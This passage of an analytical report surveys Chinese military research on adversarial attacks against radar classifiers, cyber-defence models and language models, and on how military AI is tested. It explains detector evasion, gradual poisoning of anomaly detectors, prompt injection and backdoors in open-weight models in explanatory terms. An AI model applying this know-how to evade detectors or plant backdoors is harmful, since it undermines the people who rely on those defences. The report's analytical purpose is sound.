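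Researchers normally calculate a fooling rate from images that the classifier gets right to begin with, which on MSTAR is nearly all of them. In the new data, however, a classifier trained on open ground and then used in a city or a wood misclassifies at least two-thirds of images even without an attack. For now, parking under trees may protect a truck from such a classifier better than three carefully designed reflectors would. This advantage would shrink if the enemy had trained its classifier on images of woodland, as it surely would try to.

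Research elsewhere in 2025 and 2026 has mostly used the older methods. Lemeire and colleagues still used MSTAR. *ARMOR* (2026), which is about making radar recognition both robust and efficient, defines robustness as accuracy under PGD. NUDT's engineers learned almost nothing about reflectors from that same test. *SAMBA* (2026) presents a newer radar foundation model and cites SARATR-X.

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai has moved closer to NUDT's original concern. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that radar classifiers still rely heavily on the background, and fooled them by slightly warping the image. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) criticise existing attacks on radar detectors for ignoring physical limits. As a step towards a physical attack, they propose a patch that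 weakens part of the image, an effect they think electronic jamming could produce.

NUDT was probably better placed than most to run the missing experiment. Bowen Peng co-wrote the ATRNet-STAR paper, and the project's contractor had radar drones, 40 types of vehicle and permission to fly. The team also set out corner reflectors on the ground to measure how sharp the images were. Attaching a few more reflectors to a truck would have added little to the cost of the nearly two-year project, but the paper doesn't mention any such test.

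## What do they publish on cyber defence and language models?

Programs that detect spam, intruders and malware have faced real attackers for decades, unlike the radar experiments, which used an imaginary enemy. These attackers change their methods, and a malware writer can rewrite a program the day after a detector catches it, much faster than an army can repaint its tanks.

Yu, Yan and Zhou (2022), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Cyberspace Defense*, reviewed research on attacking and protecting the machine-learning models used in cyber defence. Yu was a doctoral student and Zhou an associate professor at NUDT's College of Systems Engineering. Yan was a professor at Shenzhen University, a civilian institution, and civilian science and talent funds paid for the work. They listed 24 earlier surveys of attacks on machine learning, of which only two were about cyber defence,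 one on intrusion detectors and one on malicious PDF files. They warned that a model added to strengthen a network's defences may become the weakest part of those defences.

### Files that still have to work

Yu and colleagues propose that engineers first describe the attacker, including which data the attacker can reach, what they want and how much they know, and then judge the model against that description.

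| Attack | When it happens | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | While the model is in use | Get a malicious file or connection past the detector |
| Poisoning for integrity, including backdoors | During training | Make the model overlook particular malware |
| Poisoning for availability | During training | Cause so many errors that the detector is useless |
| Privacy theft | At any stage | Copy the model or learn about its training data |

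Evasion resembles the attacks on image classifiers, except that altering a few bytes of a program may make it crash, while altering a few pixels of a photograph does not ruin it. Attackers therefore often add material and leave the working parts alone. In a *mimicry attack*, the attacker adds harmless features to a malicious file until the detector classifies it as harmless. *Reverse mimicry* hides malicious content in a harmless file. Attackers can also use the model's gradient if they know the model, or rely on transfer if they don't.

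Some of the defences are familiar too, including adversarial training and giving the model fewer features. Using fewer features leaves the attacker less to manipulate but may make the model less accurate on ordinary files. *Defensive distillation* trains a second model on a first model's probabilities instead of on plain labels, which smooths the gradient that attackers follow. Yu and colleagues note that it does badly against a stronger attack called C&W, named after the American researchers Carlini and Wagner.

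Defences lagged well behind attacks at the time. The survey's table of typical evasion attacks covers seven uses of machine learning, from spam filters to programs that analyse network traffic, but its table of typical defences covers only spam filters and malware detectors. Yu and colleagues list five papers on evading intrusion detectors but no defence for those detectors.

### Poison in small doses

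Many intrusion detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when traffic differs too much from it. Normal traffic changes, so the detectors have to keep learning, which an attacker can exploit.

One of the survey's examples is a detector that accepts any traffic within a fixed distance of the average of past traffic. The attacker sends traffic just inside that limit. The detector accepts it and includes it in the average, which moves slightly towards the attacker's traffic. The next batch can then be slightly further from the original average. Security researchers call this a boiling frog attack.

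How long it takes depends on the detector's memory. Suppose the centre is the average of n = 100 readings and the attacker wants to move it by 5r. If each new reading replaces a typical old one, each poisoned reading moves the centre by r/n, and the attacker needs 5 × 100 = 500 of them. If the detector never discards a reading, the centre moves less each time. After m poisoned readings it has moved by roughly

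r × ln((n + m)/n)

To reach 5r, m has to be about n × (e⁵ − 1), which is almost 15,000. Both figures assume that no legitimate traffic arrives in the meantime to pull the centre back. A long memory therefore protects the detector but also makes it slow to adapt to legitimate changes, such as new software on the network.

Yu and colleagues describe *data sanitization* as a remedy, in which engineers treat poisoned examples as outliers and remove them. This should work against clumsy poisoning, but it is less promising against a patient attacker who keeps readings inside the limit so that they won't be outliers.

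### Little to find on language models

The survey's timeline ends in February 2021, 21 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The same problems have since appeared in new forms with language models. Many systems now use *retrieval*, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best matches along with the user's question. This can reduce hallucination, because the model has a text to work from. But anyone who can add a document to the collection can influence the answers, which is called *retrieval poisoning*. A document can also contain instructions that the model treats as the user's (*prompt injection*). Prompt injection matters most for *agents*, systems in which the model takes actions as well as writing text.

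No paper from 2025 or 2026 on these subjects, or on language-model backdoors or jailbreaks, has been found with a confirmed NUDT or AMS affiliation. This is weak evidence about what the two institutions work on. NUDT has a large computer college, and its researchers may well have written papers that are hard to find among the many published on language models.

大数据与决策国家级重点实验室's *2026 年度开放基金指南* (2026), a funding guide from an NUDT laboratory for big data and decision-making, lists 12 research topics, four of which mention agents in their titles. One calls for methods that use agents to combine data from different domains and to carry out trustworthy evaluation, and another for trustworthy joint decisions by several agents. A third is about data analysis agents that improve themselves. Such agents would be harder to approve, because test results may no longer hold once an agent has changed.

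None of the 12 titles mentions backdoors, jailbreaks or any other attack. "Trustworthy" could include resistance to attacks, but it could equally mean that the data are accurate and the agents agree with one another.

In *Research and insights on multimodal large models in military intelligence*, Lei, Wu and Wang (2026) review models that handle images and other data as well as text, and examine how five typical models could be used in future combat. Two of the three give their affiliation as "Military Science, Beijing", which is probably AMS. The older research on camouflage and radar is relevant to these models, because an image that deceives the part of a model that handles images can also distort the text the model writes.

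### ChatBIT and the words it got right

The military's own language models are better documented. ChatBIT became known abroad in November 2024, when Reuters reported that researchers with links to AMS had built it on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. The researchers had published their work earlier that year as *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) in *National Defense Technology*, a journal that NUDT publishes. Three of the six authors were at Beijing Institute of Technology, one was at Minzu University of China, and two were at AMS, one in its military information research centre and the other in the Defense Innovation Institute.

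They wanted a model for open-source intelligence, which means learning about foreign militaries from public material, but wrote that existing models hallucinated too much for this. They collected about 100,000 dialogues online and *fine-tuned* LLaMA-13B on them, meaning they continued its training on this narrower material. They then compared the result with Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned version of LLaMA, on questions about military knowledge.

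| Measure | What it counts | ChatBIT's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | How much of the answer's wording appears in a model answer | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words the two answers share | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words they share | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words they share in the same order | 1.59 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but their measures don't support that because they count matching words, regardless of whether a statement is true. Suppose the reference answer is "The ship carries 64 missiles". The wrong answer "The ship carries 46 missiles" matches four of the five words and scores 80% on the simplest version of ROUGE-1, while the correct answer "It has sixty-four" scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

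The team set out to reduce hallucination but measured something else. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the style of its training dialogues, so if the test questions came from the same collection, ChatBIT would have gained points just by sounding like the expected answers. In a direct test for hallucination, specialists would have checked each factual statement, which is slow and expensive. The paper's abstract doesn't mention such a test or any attempt to deceive the model.

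Deception is a particular concern for this use because much of the public material about a foreign military comes from that military or its supporters, who may want a Chinese analyst to believe something false. Wang, Hsieh and Wu (2025) raise a related worry about military data in *2025 中共政軍發展評估報告*, a Taiwanese assessment of the PLA. Such data are secret and specialised, so private companies can't easily obtain, clean or label them. Wang, Hsieh and Wu ask whether models trained on such a narrow supply of data will hallucinate more or pick up tainted values, but don't answer the question.

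### DeepSeek in the tenders

ChatBIT's base model dates from early 2023 and was soon outdated. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the PLA and its suppliers had a much stronger domestic model. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records that year and found a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek models. Only one mentioned Qwen, made by DeepSeek's rival Alibaba.

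The state arms company Norinco showed a vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's model and can carry out combat support by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Beihang University applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow, low-flying targets. PLA hospitals use DeepSeek for administration, according to the Taiwanese assessment. Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed, and a patent application does not prove that the system has been built.

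The developers' published results were mostly about speed. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that a team of human planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify this. The comparison is odd because 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours is about one every 17 seconds, which is too fast for any planning staff to seriously study terrain, forces and options. Either the human figure is a guess or each "assessment" was a very small task, and neither figure measures whether the assessments were right.

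Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026) came closer to testing reliability. They built a wargame planning system around DeepSeek-V3, with a memory and a procedure for revising plans during the game, and report that the model planned and followed instructions well. It isn't clear whether any of the three works at NUDT or AMS. A staff assistant needs to follow instructions, but a model that does so well may also follow instructions in a captured document, unless someone has trained and tested it to distinguish them from its user's.

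The emphasis on speed matches demand within the PLA. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes*, experts from AMS and elsewhere in the PLA want large models to respond and decide quickly so that commanders understand the battlefield better.

### An assistant for battalion commanders

In April 2026 several outlets reported that NUDT researchers had designed an assistant for battalion headquarters. According to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026), Bo Huang of NUDT was the lead author of the paper on the system, published on March 12 in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*. The system uses language models to sort incoming reports, pick out the important ones and flag what the commander still doesn't know.

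NUDT had worked on this task before it used language models. *Commander's Critical Information Requirements Generation Method Based on Knowledge Graph* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to work out which facts a commander most needs. Deng, Jiang and colleagues were at the NUDT college in Wuhan, which the PLA has since made part of another university. A *knowledge graph* stores facts as links between named things, such as a unit and the bridge it holds. It takes a lot of work to build and handles unexpected wording in reports poorly, but an officer who doubts an answer can look up the entry behind it. A language model can read almost any wording but may invent facts.

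The researchers tested the new system in a simulated beach landing with five military experts who had served for an average of 12 years. The main reported results were a 43% gain in speed and a figure of over 90% for handling important information under electronic jamming.

It is unclear what either number means. CW Pakistan writes that the command team could act 43% faster than before, which suggests that people worked with the system and then without it. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, which relies on the *South China Morning Post*, says the AI itself decided 43% faster than experienced commanders. The first account describes a useful tool, but the second describes a replacement for the commander, which would fit poorly with the *PLA Daily* position, as Lim describes it, that machines may draft options but a person has final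 authority.

The 90% figure may be *recall*, the share of important items that a system finds. CW Pakistan describes it as the AI's "memory", which could be a misunderstanding of the term. If the figure is recall, readers also need to know what share of the items the system flags are important. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 messages are vital. A program that marks all 1,000 as vital has perfect recall but is useless. A program with 90% recall finds 18 of the 20, and the commander doesn't know that any are missing.

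The jamming test is still the closest thing to a security test in any of these military language-model projects. It shows some robustness to lost or garbled information. An enemy could also send false reports that arrive intact, and neither outlet mentions a test of that.

It is also unclear whether the PLA has deployed the system, although CW Pakistan's headline says it has. The article itself describes software inside a command platform capable of supporting a battalion, and The Defense Post describes a test. Caution is sensible because an earlier newspaper story badly misreported a paper in the same journal. In January 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, including one from the technology company Baidu. Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in Hong Kong on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking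 the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) argued that the paper was vague and badly written, and that it described neither a military AI nor an experiment on the commercial models.

### Checking a model that someone else trained

ChatBIT and the DeepSeek projects start from *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify the models. These models appeal to the PLA because training a large model from scratch takes many advanced chips, and the United States restricts their sale to China. Zhu Qichao, the NUDT strategist, told Reuters in 2024 that the restrictions had affected research "to some degree".

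The drawback of an open-weight model is that somebody else trained it. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), by researchers in Hong Kong and Taiwan, concentrates on attackers who have full access to a model during training. The model's developer has that access, and so would a spy on its staff. This is a reason for precaution, but it isn't evidence that Meta or DeepSeek has planted a backdoor.

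A buyer can easily check that a downloaded file is the one the developer published by comparing digital fingerprints. This detects tampering after publication but not a backdoor that was already in the file. Testing every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible three-word triggers, and a computer testing 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years. Fine-tuning on military texts may not remove the backdoor either. If the trigger never appears in those texts, nothing in the training pushes the model to unlearn its response.

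Better methods look inside the model for phrases that have an unusually strong effect on its output, or for internal activity that ordinary text doesn't produce. These methods require access to the model's parameters, and that access is one advantage of an open-weight model over a foreign online service. They aren't guaranteed to work, and the Hong Kong and Taiwanese researchers describe attacks that have evolved along with the defences.

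Using a Chinese model removes some of the worry about an American supplier. Reuters links DeepSeek's popularity to Beijing's pursuit of "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology. But if a Chinese model is trained on text from the internet, its training data still includes what foreigners put there.

Open weights also help the PLA's opponents. An opponent who reads in a public tender that the PLA wants DeepSeek can download the same model and practise attacks on it. The NUDT radar team had to guess at its opponent's network and hope that an attack developed on a stand-in would transfer. Fine-tuning changes the model somewhat, so not every attack will carry over, but the downloaded model is a far better stand-in than anything the radar team had. Yu and colleagues cite an 1883 work on military ciphers by Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued that a cipher must stay secure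 even after the enemy has captured the system. By that standard, the PLA should test its models on the assumption that its opponents know the base model.

DataExa, a company in Xiamen, sells military software that combines DeepSeek-R1 with a knowledge graph, and the Taiwanese assessment names both AMS and NUDT among its customers. China:Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes MilClaw, a military version of the AI agent OpenClaw that DataExa launched in March 2026. A unit that uses MilClaw depends on DataExa, on OpenClaw's developers and on whoever trained the language model inside it. A flaw in OpenClaw may also exist in MilClaw until DataExa fixes it. The Taiwanese assessment cites an American count of 2,857 AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024, which went to 1,560 organisations.

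Few of those buyers could examine a large model themselves. At least one PLA group has started on the problem, as the RAND survey found a paper from the Army Research Institute on evaluating defences against backdoors. NUDT and AMS would also be well suited to this work, because they have computing staff and long experience of fooling other people's models. Until the checks improve, limiting what a model can do is the easier precaution. A backdoor in an assistant that can only summarise reports will do less damage than one in an agent that can also send orders, though a false summary at the wrong moment could still lose a battle.

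## How do they propose to test military AI?

Engineers at the two institutions have published ways to score an image classifier under attack, build test sets and generate difficult inputs automatically. Most of this work surveys other people's methods or outlines procedures that nobody is known to have used. No public evidence shows that the PLA has accepted or rejected an AI system because of such a test.

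### Why a radio is easier to test

*Test and evaluation* is how a military decides whether a system works well enough to deploy. Engineers testing a radio can write down beforehand what it must do, such as carry speech over 30 kilometres through a given level of noise, and then measure whether it does.

Ordinary equipment is hard to test mainly because trials are expensive and testers have few samples. *Practice of the test evaluation of satellite mobile communication system* lists both problems for satellite communications. Missile testing is similar. If ten test missiles all hit, the true failure rate could still be about 26%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that all ten would hit.

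A classifier has nearly the opposite problem. It can easily process a million pictures, but nobody can fully specify what a tank looks like in a picture, which is why engineers train a model on examples. They can only compare its answers with human labels.

Engineers also cannot try every input. The smallest images in NUDT's 2022 radar study have 7,744 pixels. If each pixel can have 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible images has 18,650 digits. Engineers have to test a sample, and the result holds only for images that resemble it.

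An opponent makes this worse by exploiting rare errors. A classifier that gets one image in 1,000 wrong is very accurate when images arrive at random, but an opponent who finds out which image it gets wrong can present that image every time.

Armies faced adaptive opponents long before AI. In *国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示*, Wang Zhi (2019), who worked at the PLA's Unit 91776, argues that electronic warfare equipment needs trials in a realistic battlefield environment because it has to work against an enemy. Wang defines an *operational test* as one that checks, in near-combat conditions and against opposition, whether equipment can carry out its mission. But while engineers can calculate roughly how much jamming power will drown out a radio, they have no comparable formula for the weak points of a deep network and have to search for them.

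### Counting mistakes under attack

NUDT's fullest treatment of the subject is *A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2022). All four authors were at the College of Systems Engineering, and three listed test and evaluation as a research field. One of the three, Professor Yang Kewei, also listed defence procurement. The paper's examples are civilian, though, including patterned glasses that unlocked 19 phone models and road markings that sent a Tesla into the wrong lane.

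Li and colleagues describe two ways to evaluate a model. One is to test attacks and defences against each other repeatedly and publish a ranking. The other, which they prefer, is to calculate measures of the model's robustness. They list 35 of these measures and rate each with one to four stars for how closely it relates to adversarial robustness.

The simplest measure is accuracy under attack, the share of altered images that the model still labels correctly. The opposite measure is the share that the model gets wrong. The review calls it "adversarial accuracy" in English, which is confusing because a higher figure means a worse model.

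The review's measure also differs slightly from the fooling rate in the radar papers. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and an attack reduces that to 40. The review's measure counts all 60 mistakes, giving 60%. A fooling rate calculated only from the 90 images the model originally labeled correctly is 50/90, or 56%. The gap grows as the model gets worse on ordinary images, so it could be large for a classifier working in unfamiliar terrain.

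Li and colleagues give three rules for a fair test, which they take from a 2019 paper by Carlini and others:

- Testers should choose attacks that suit the model and try many settings. An attack designed for a different kind of model, or run only on its default settings, may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness.
- They should also report accuracy on unaltered images, because adversarial training can lower it.
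- They should decide whether the worst case or the average matters for the intended use. If they report an average, they should also report how much the results vary.

The first rule is the hardest to satisfy. For example, a tester who used only PGD would have missed how easily false reflectors fooled NUDT's PGD-trained radar network.

### The distance to the nearest mistake

Accuracy under attack depends on which attack the tester uses. A more fundamental measure is the *smallest successful perturbation*, the smallest change to an image that makes the model give a wrong answer. The larger this change, the more robust the model is on that image.

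For a linear classifier the calculation is easy. The four-pixel example at the start had weights of 2, −1, 1 and −2, and the original total was 0.3, which meant "tank". If an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, the total can fall by at most ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, which is 6. The label is therefore on the point of changing when

ε = 0.3 / (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 0.05

Any larger change can turn the tank into a truck.

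A deep network has no such simple formula. Many networks consist of neurons that either pass on a signal or output zero, and an exact calculation may have to consider every combination of these states. Fifty neurons have about a thousand trillion combinations. Li and colleagues note that checking properties of this kind is *NP-complete*, which means no known method is fast in every case.

Engineers therefore try to find upper and lower bounds on the true value. Any successful attack gives an *upper bound*, since the smallest successful change can't be larger than one that has already worked. A proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer gives a *certified lower bound*.

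In the four-pixel example, the original attack succeeded by changing each pixel by 0.1, so the upper bound is 0.1. An engineer can get a quick lower bound by treating all four weights as if they were as large as the largest, which is 2. The total then falls by at most 8ε, so no attack on the tank image can succeed if ε is below 0.3/8 = 0.0375.

| Result | Size of change | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
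| Certified lower bound | 0.0375 | No smaller change can succeed |
| Exact value | 0.05 | The label is about to change |
| Upper bound from the attack | 0.1 | A change this large has succeeded |

A tester who knew only the upper bound would think the model is twice as robust as it is. The lower bound is safer because it underestimates robustness, but a very cautious one may be too small to be useful.

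Proving such bounds is a form of *formal verification*, which uses mathematics to show that a system has a property for every input in a defined range. One method in the review, CROWN, sets simple upper and lower limits on each neuron's response and calculates how far the network's output could move. Li and colleagues report that it raised certified bounds by 26% over an earlier method. CROWN could handle a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. Another method, CLEVER, estimates the lower bound from how steeply the network's output changes near the image. It doesn't require an attack, but its estimate is weaker than a proof because it relies on samples.

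All the verification tools in the review come from outside NUDT, and it is unclear from the review whether the university has built its own. A proof covers only the changes the engineer has defined, so it offers no guarantee against a much larger change, such as new paint on a vehicle.

### Which model is better?

Even a tester who knows the exact distances can't always tell which of two models to buy. In this invented example, the tester knows the smallest successful change for each of five images.

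| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful change, by image | 0.01, 0.02, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 |
| Average | 0.068 | 0.048 |
| Accuracy if the attacker may change pixels by 0.03 | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy if the attacker may change pixels by 0.07 | 60% | 0% |

Model A has the better average score, but Model B is perfect against a weak attacker and useless against a stronger one. The scores are therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what the opponent can do.

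Li and colleagues give their top rating to several measures that plot accuracy against the size of the change, which would reveal this pattern. They give only three stars to accuracy under a single attack, although it is among the measures researchers use most. To draw one of the plots, the *piecewise sampling curve*, testers divide the range of changes into steps, search for the most successful attack at each step and join the results. The area under the curve gives one number for comparing models, which is convenient but can again hide the crossing between A and B.

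Two of the other measures they recommend have weaknesses. The first is the model's average confidence in the correct answer, which the review's formula calculates only from attacks that failed. A model that resisted one attack in 100, with 99% confidence, would score higher than a model that resisted 90 with an average confidence of 80%. The measure is of little use unless the tester also reports how many attacks failed.

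The second is the *empirical boundary distance*. The tester moves away from the image in several directions at right angles to one another, records the shortest distance at which the label changes, and averages this over many images. The result depends on which directions the tester uses. In the four-pixel example, changing one pixel at a time gives a shortest distance of 0.15. The true shortest straight-line distance, which requires changing all four pixels together, is about 0.095, so the measure here overstates the model's robustness by more than half.

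The review also covers *neuron coverage*, an idea from software testing. Programmers check how much of a program's code their tests run, and AI engineers can similarly count how many neurons their test images activate. Li and colleagues give the coverage measures only one star. They cite evidence that higher coverage doesn't make a model more robust, but they think it makes the test results more believable.

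The review's greatest limitation for an army may be that Li and colleagues regard a test as meaningless if a person can see that someone has altered the image. That makes sense for research on faint pixel changes, but it would exclude the strange, obvious paint on the AMS team's toy car. Visible changes could still matter to an army because a drone operator with hundreds of video feeds may never look at the image that fooled the software.

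The data and tools are civilian too. The most common test sets are MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs of animals and vehicles) and ImageNet (a huge collection of everyday photographs). The review covers ten software packages for attack and defence, four of them Chinese and none from NUDT or AMS. A military tester could use the same formulas but would need different images.

Li and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. They write that real opponents rarely have full access to a model and may combine deliberate changes with natural noise or exploit the way a system makes decisions over time. Black-box attacks were still weaker than researchers wanted, so withstanding one was poor evidence that a model was safe. They call for tests that combine several kinds of interference and for a common framework to make results comparable.

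### Using AI to find faults in AI

Testers need inputs before they can calculate any of these measures. *AI-Assisted Security Testing Techniques for Intelligent Systems* (陈, 李 and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into building benchmarks and generating test cases. All four authors were at the AMS Institute of Systems Engineering. The English abstract presents a framework for AI-assisted testing, while the Chinese one describes a comparison of existing research on the two steps. Neither abstract mentions a trial on a particular system.

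A *benchmark* is a fixed set of inputs, correct answers and scoring rules. Every supplier takes the same test, so the buyer can compare their scores. A fixed test becomes less useful over time, because suppliers may train their models to do well on it and it can't include forms of deception that nobody had thought of when it was made. ATRNet-STAR, the radar dataset, is a benchmark that NUDT has built.

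*Test case generation* produces new inputs that are likely to cause mistakes. A program might start with a photograph of a truck and add fog, turn the truck slightly or cover part of it. It runs each version through the model being tested, keeps those that cause errors or unusual behaviour, and alters them further. A generative model can also create a new scene, such as the same truck in snow.

Test images generated by AI are hard to label reliably. A tester who rotates a picture of a truck by five degrees can reuse the old label, but a generator asked to draw a new truck may produce something that doesn't look like one. If the model under test then fails to recognize it, the generator is at fault. People can check the pictures, but that gives up much of the speed that was the reason for using AI. The generator may also have been trained on the same kind of data as the model under test, and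 so have the same gaps in what it has learned. It would then be unlikely to draw the unfamiliar camouflage that an enemy would use.

The two steps work best together. Testers can use generated cases to find a new weakness, then add checked examples of it to the benchmark so that the next supplier is tested on them too.

陈 and colleagues published their paper in 智能安全, whose English title is *Artificial Intelligence Security*. The AMS Defense Innovation Institute, which also produced the camouflage research, publishes the journal. The 2024 issues belong to its third volume, which suggests that it began in 2022. The paper comes from a different AMS institute, but because the academy is the same, its publication there is weaker evidence of outside scrutiny than publication in an unrelated journal would be.

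### Making sense of trial data

A field trial of a drone can produce video, radio logs, position data and written reports. In *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system*, Jin and Bao (2026) propose using language models to help analyse such material from trials of military AI. They combine this with causal inference, methods for distinguishing what caused a result from what merely happened alongside it.

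In a hypothetical trial, for example, an army tests two versions of a drone's target-recognition software, and most of the new version's flights happen to take place in good weather.

| Software | Correct in clear weather | Correct in fog | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 9 of 10 | 16 of 40 | 25 of 50 |
| New version | 36 of 40 | 4 of 10 | 40 of 50 |

The new version was correct 80% of the time and the old version 50%, but only because the new version was tested more often in clear weather. Both versions were right 90% of the time in clear weather and 40% of the time in fog. An analyst can correct for this only if somebody recorded the weather. The comparison may still be wrong if the enemy team also jammed some of the flights and nobody recorded which ones.

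Jin and Bao set out an overall architecture and the main technologies it would need. The phrase "preliminary exploration" in their title is accurate, since the abstract describes no working system and no results from a real trial. Bao's field is equipment test and evaluation, but neither author has a confirmed affiliation with NUDT or AMS.

The journal published the paper in May 2026 but received it in January 2024, and Jin and Bao had looked up most of their online references in December 2023. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the reading and sorting that Jin and Bao propose should now be much easier. But better models don't supply missing trial records. If a model invented a figure in an evaluation report, that could also help a bad system get into service, so someone would have to check the analysis against the original data.

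Zhang and Li (2025) take a similar approach in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, using language models to analyse combat simulations. They write that a single instruction to a model doesn't produce a good, well-organised report, and propose a method to overcome this. It is unclear whether they work for either institution. In January 2026, the journal that published Jin and Bao also published a paper on evaluating autonomous systems that has causal analysis in its title. One of its authors, Jianbin Sun, appears to be the corresponding author of NUDT's 2022 review. If so, Sun has moved from image classifiers to whole systems.

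### A standard without pass marks

The most detailed of these documents is *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (2025), a standard from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional association. It took effect on September 12, 2025. The 17 organisations that drafted it include Beihang University, which is listed first, several state arms and shipbuilding bodies, and the University of Warwick in Britain, but not NUDT or AMS. One drafter has almost the same name as the AMS Institute of Systems Engineering but belongs to the state shipbuilding company.

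Some of the requirements are ordinary good engineering. Developers must record which data and settings produced each version of a model and keep a stable older version to return to. The model must output a confidence score, which developers must *calibrate* so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. They also need a plan for low-confidence answers, such as sending them to a person. For critical tasks, the standard requires backup models or a mix of different designs, which could help against camouflage that fools some detectors but not others.

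CICC defines four measures of robustness:

- *Robust accuracy* is the share of correct answers under one kind of disturbance.
- *Mean robust accuracy* is the average over several kinds.
- The *pass-all rate* is the share of inputs that the model gets right under every kind.
- The *drop* is the accuracy on undisturbed inputs minus the mean robust accuracy.

The pass-all rate is the most useful of these measures against an intelligent opponent. Suppose a model scores 80% under each of three disturbances: fog, a pixel attack and a printed patch. If the same 20 images in every 100 cause all the failures, the pass-all rate is also 80%. If each disturbance causes failures on a different 20 images, the pass-all rate is only 40%. An opponent who can choose the right disturbance for each image would then succeed 60% of the time, even though the model's mean score is still 80%.

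The standard describes 18 kinds of test. Several match attacks that NUDT and AMS engineers have studied, including transfer from a stand-in model. For the patch test, the tester varies the angle, light and distance in a simulation, then repeats the attack on site because simulated results can be wrong, as the AMS team's toy car showed. In another test, the tester tries to deceive sensors with signals of different strengths, frequencies and angles, in simulation or at a closed site. None of the 18 tests covers backdoors or jailbreaks, so a buyer of a language model would need other methods.

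CICC also includes formal verification of both the model and the code around it. Checking a property can produce a proof, a counterexample or a result of "uncertain". Verification tools often run out of time or can't produce a tight enough bound, so a buyer who treated "uncertain" as a pass would be approving the systems that are hardest to analyse.

The standard gives formulas for robustness but no pass marks, such as a minimum robust accuracy or a maximum drop in accuracy for a target-recognition system. It also presents its test methods as ones that developers *may* use. Two suppliers could therefore both follow the standard and produce results that can't be compared, unless the buyer specifies the attacks and thresholds in the contract. Standards of this type are also voluntary in China.

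The standard also contains some careless mistakes. For systems that rank results, it gives recall the same formula as precision, which is the share of a system's results that are relevant. Suppose 50 relevant reports exist and a search program returns ten, all of them relevant. Its precision is 100%. Its recall should be 20%, because it found only ten of the 50, but the standard's formula gives 100%. An intelligence unit that used this formula would not notice the 40 missing reports.

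### Do the tests decide what enters service?

The PLA requires equipment to go through formal trials. *Analysis of operational test and case evaluation of USAF space equipment*, which isn't about AI, describes operational testing as a new requirement for Chinese space equipment. It draws lessons from American practice to help the PLA test its equipment well and bring it into service quickly.

The PLA's testers are also developing new methods for conventional equipment. In *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare*, 钟, 张 and 吴 (2024), who worked at the PLA's Unit 63966, describe a digital test platform they built for one unnamed item. They modelled the terrain and other conditions digitally, then repeatedly modelled, tested and verified to make the models more credible. They report that digital trials took less time and money than trials with the real equipment. The same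 approach could give an AI system far more practice situations than a training ground could, but the simulation would have to reproduce whatever the enemy might do to deceive the system.

The PLA authors whom Bresnick surveyed complained that AI tests were costly and that standards were missing. Newer proposals address those problems, but the public evidence does not show that the PLA has adopted them. Zhang and colleagues at AMS did report testing ChatBIT, a military language model. They used a weak test, scoring the model by how closely its wording matched reference answers.

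Stronger evidence would be a PLA regulation with a minimum robustness score, a contract that made payment depend on one, or an account of a system that failed and stayed out of service. The closest public example is the exercise in which researchers from the Defense Innovation Institute tested their own AI system and used the data to improve it. The newspaper's account doesn't mention any score that the system had to reach.

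## Does the research follow military requirements, and does it serve attack or protection?

Most of these papers address PLA needs, but no public order, contract or military grant links any of the attacks on detectors or radar classifiers to a military requirement. Civilian engineers publish very similar attacks for their own reasons. It is just as hard to tell whether the research serves attack or protection, because an army could use a working attack either to hide from an enemy or to fix its own software.

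### How a requirement could reach a laboratory

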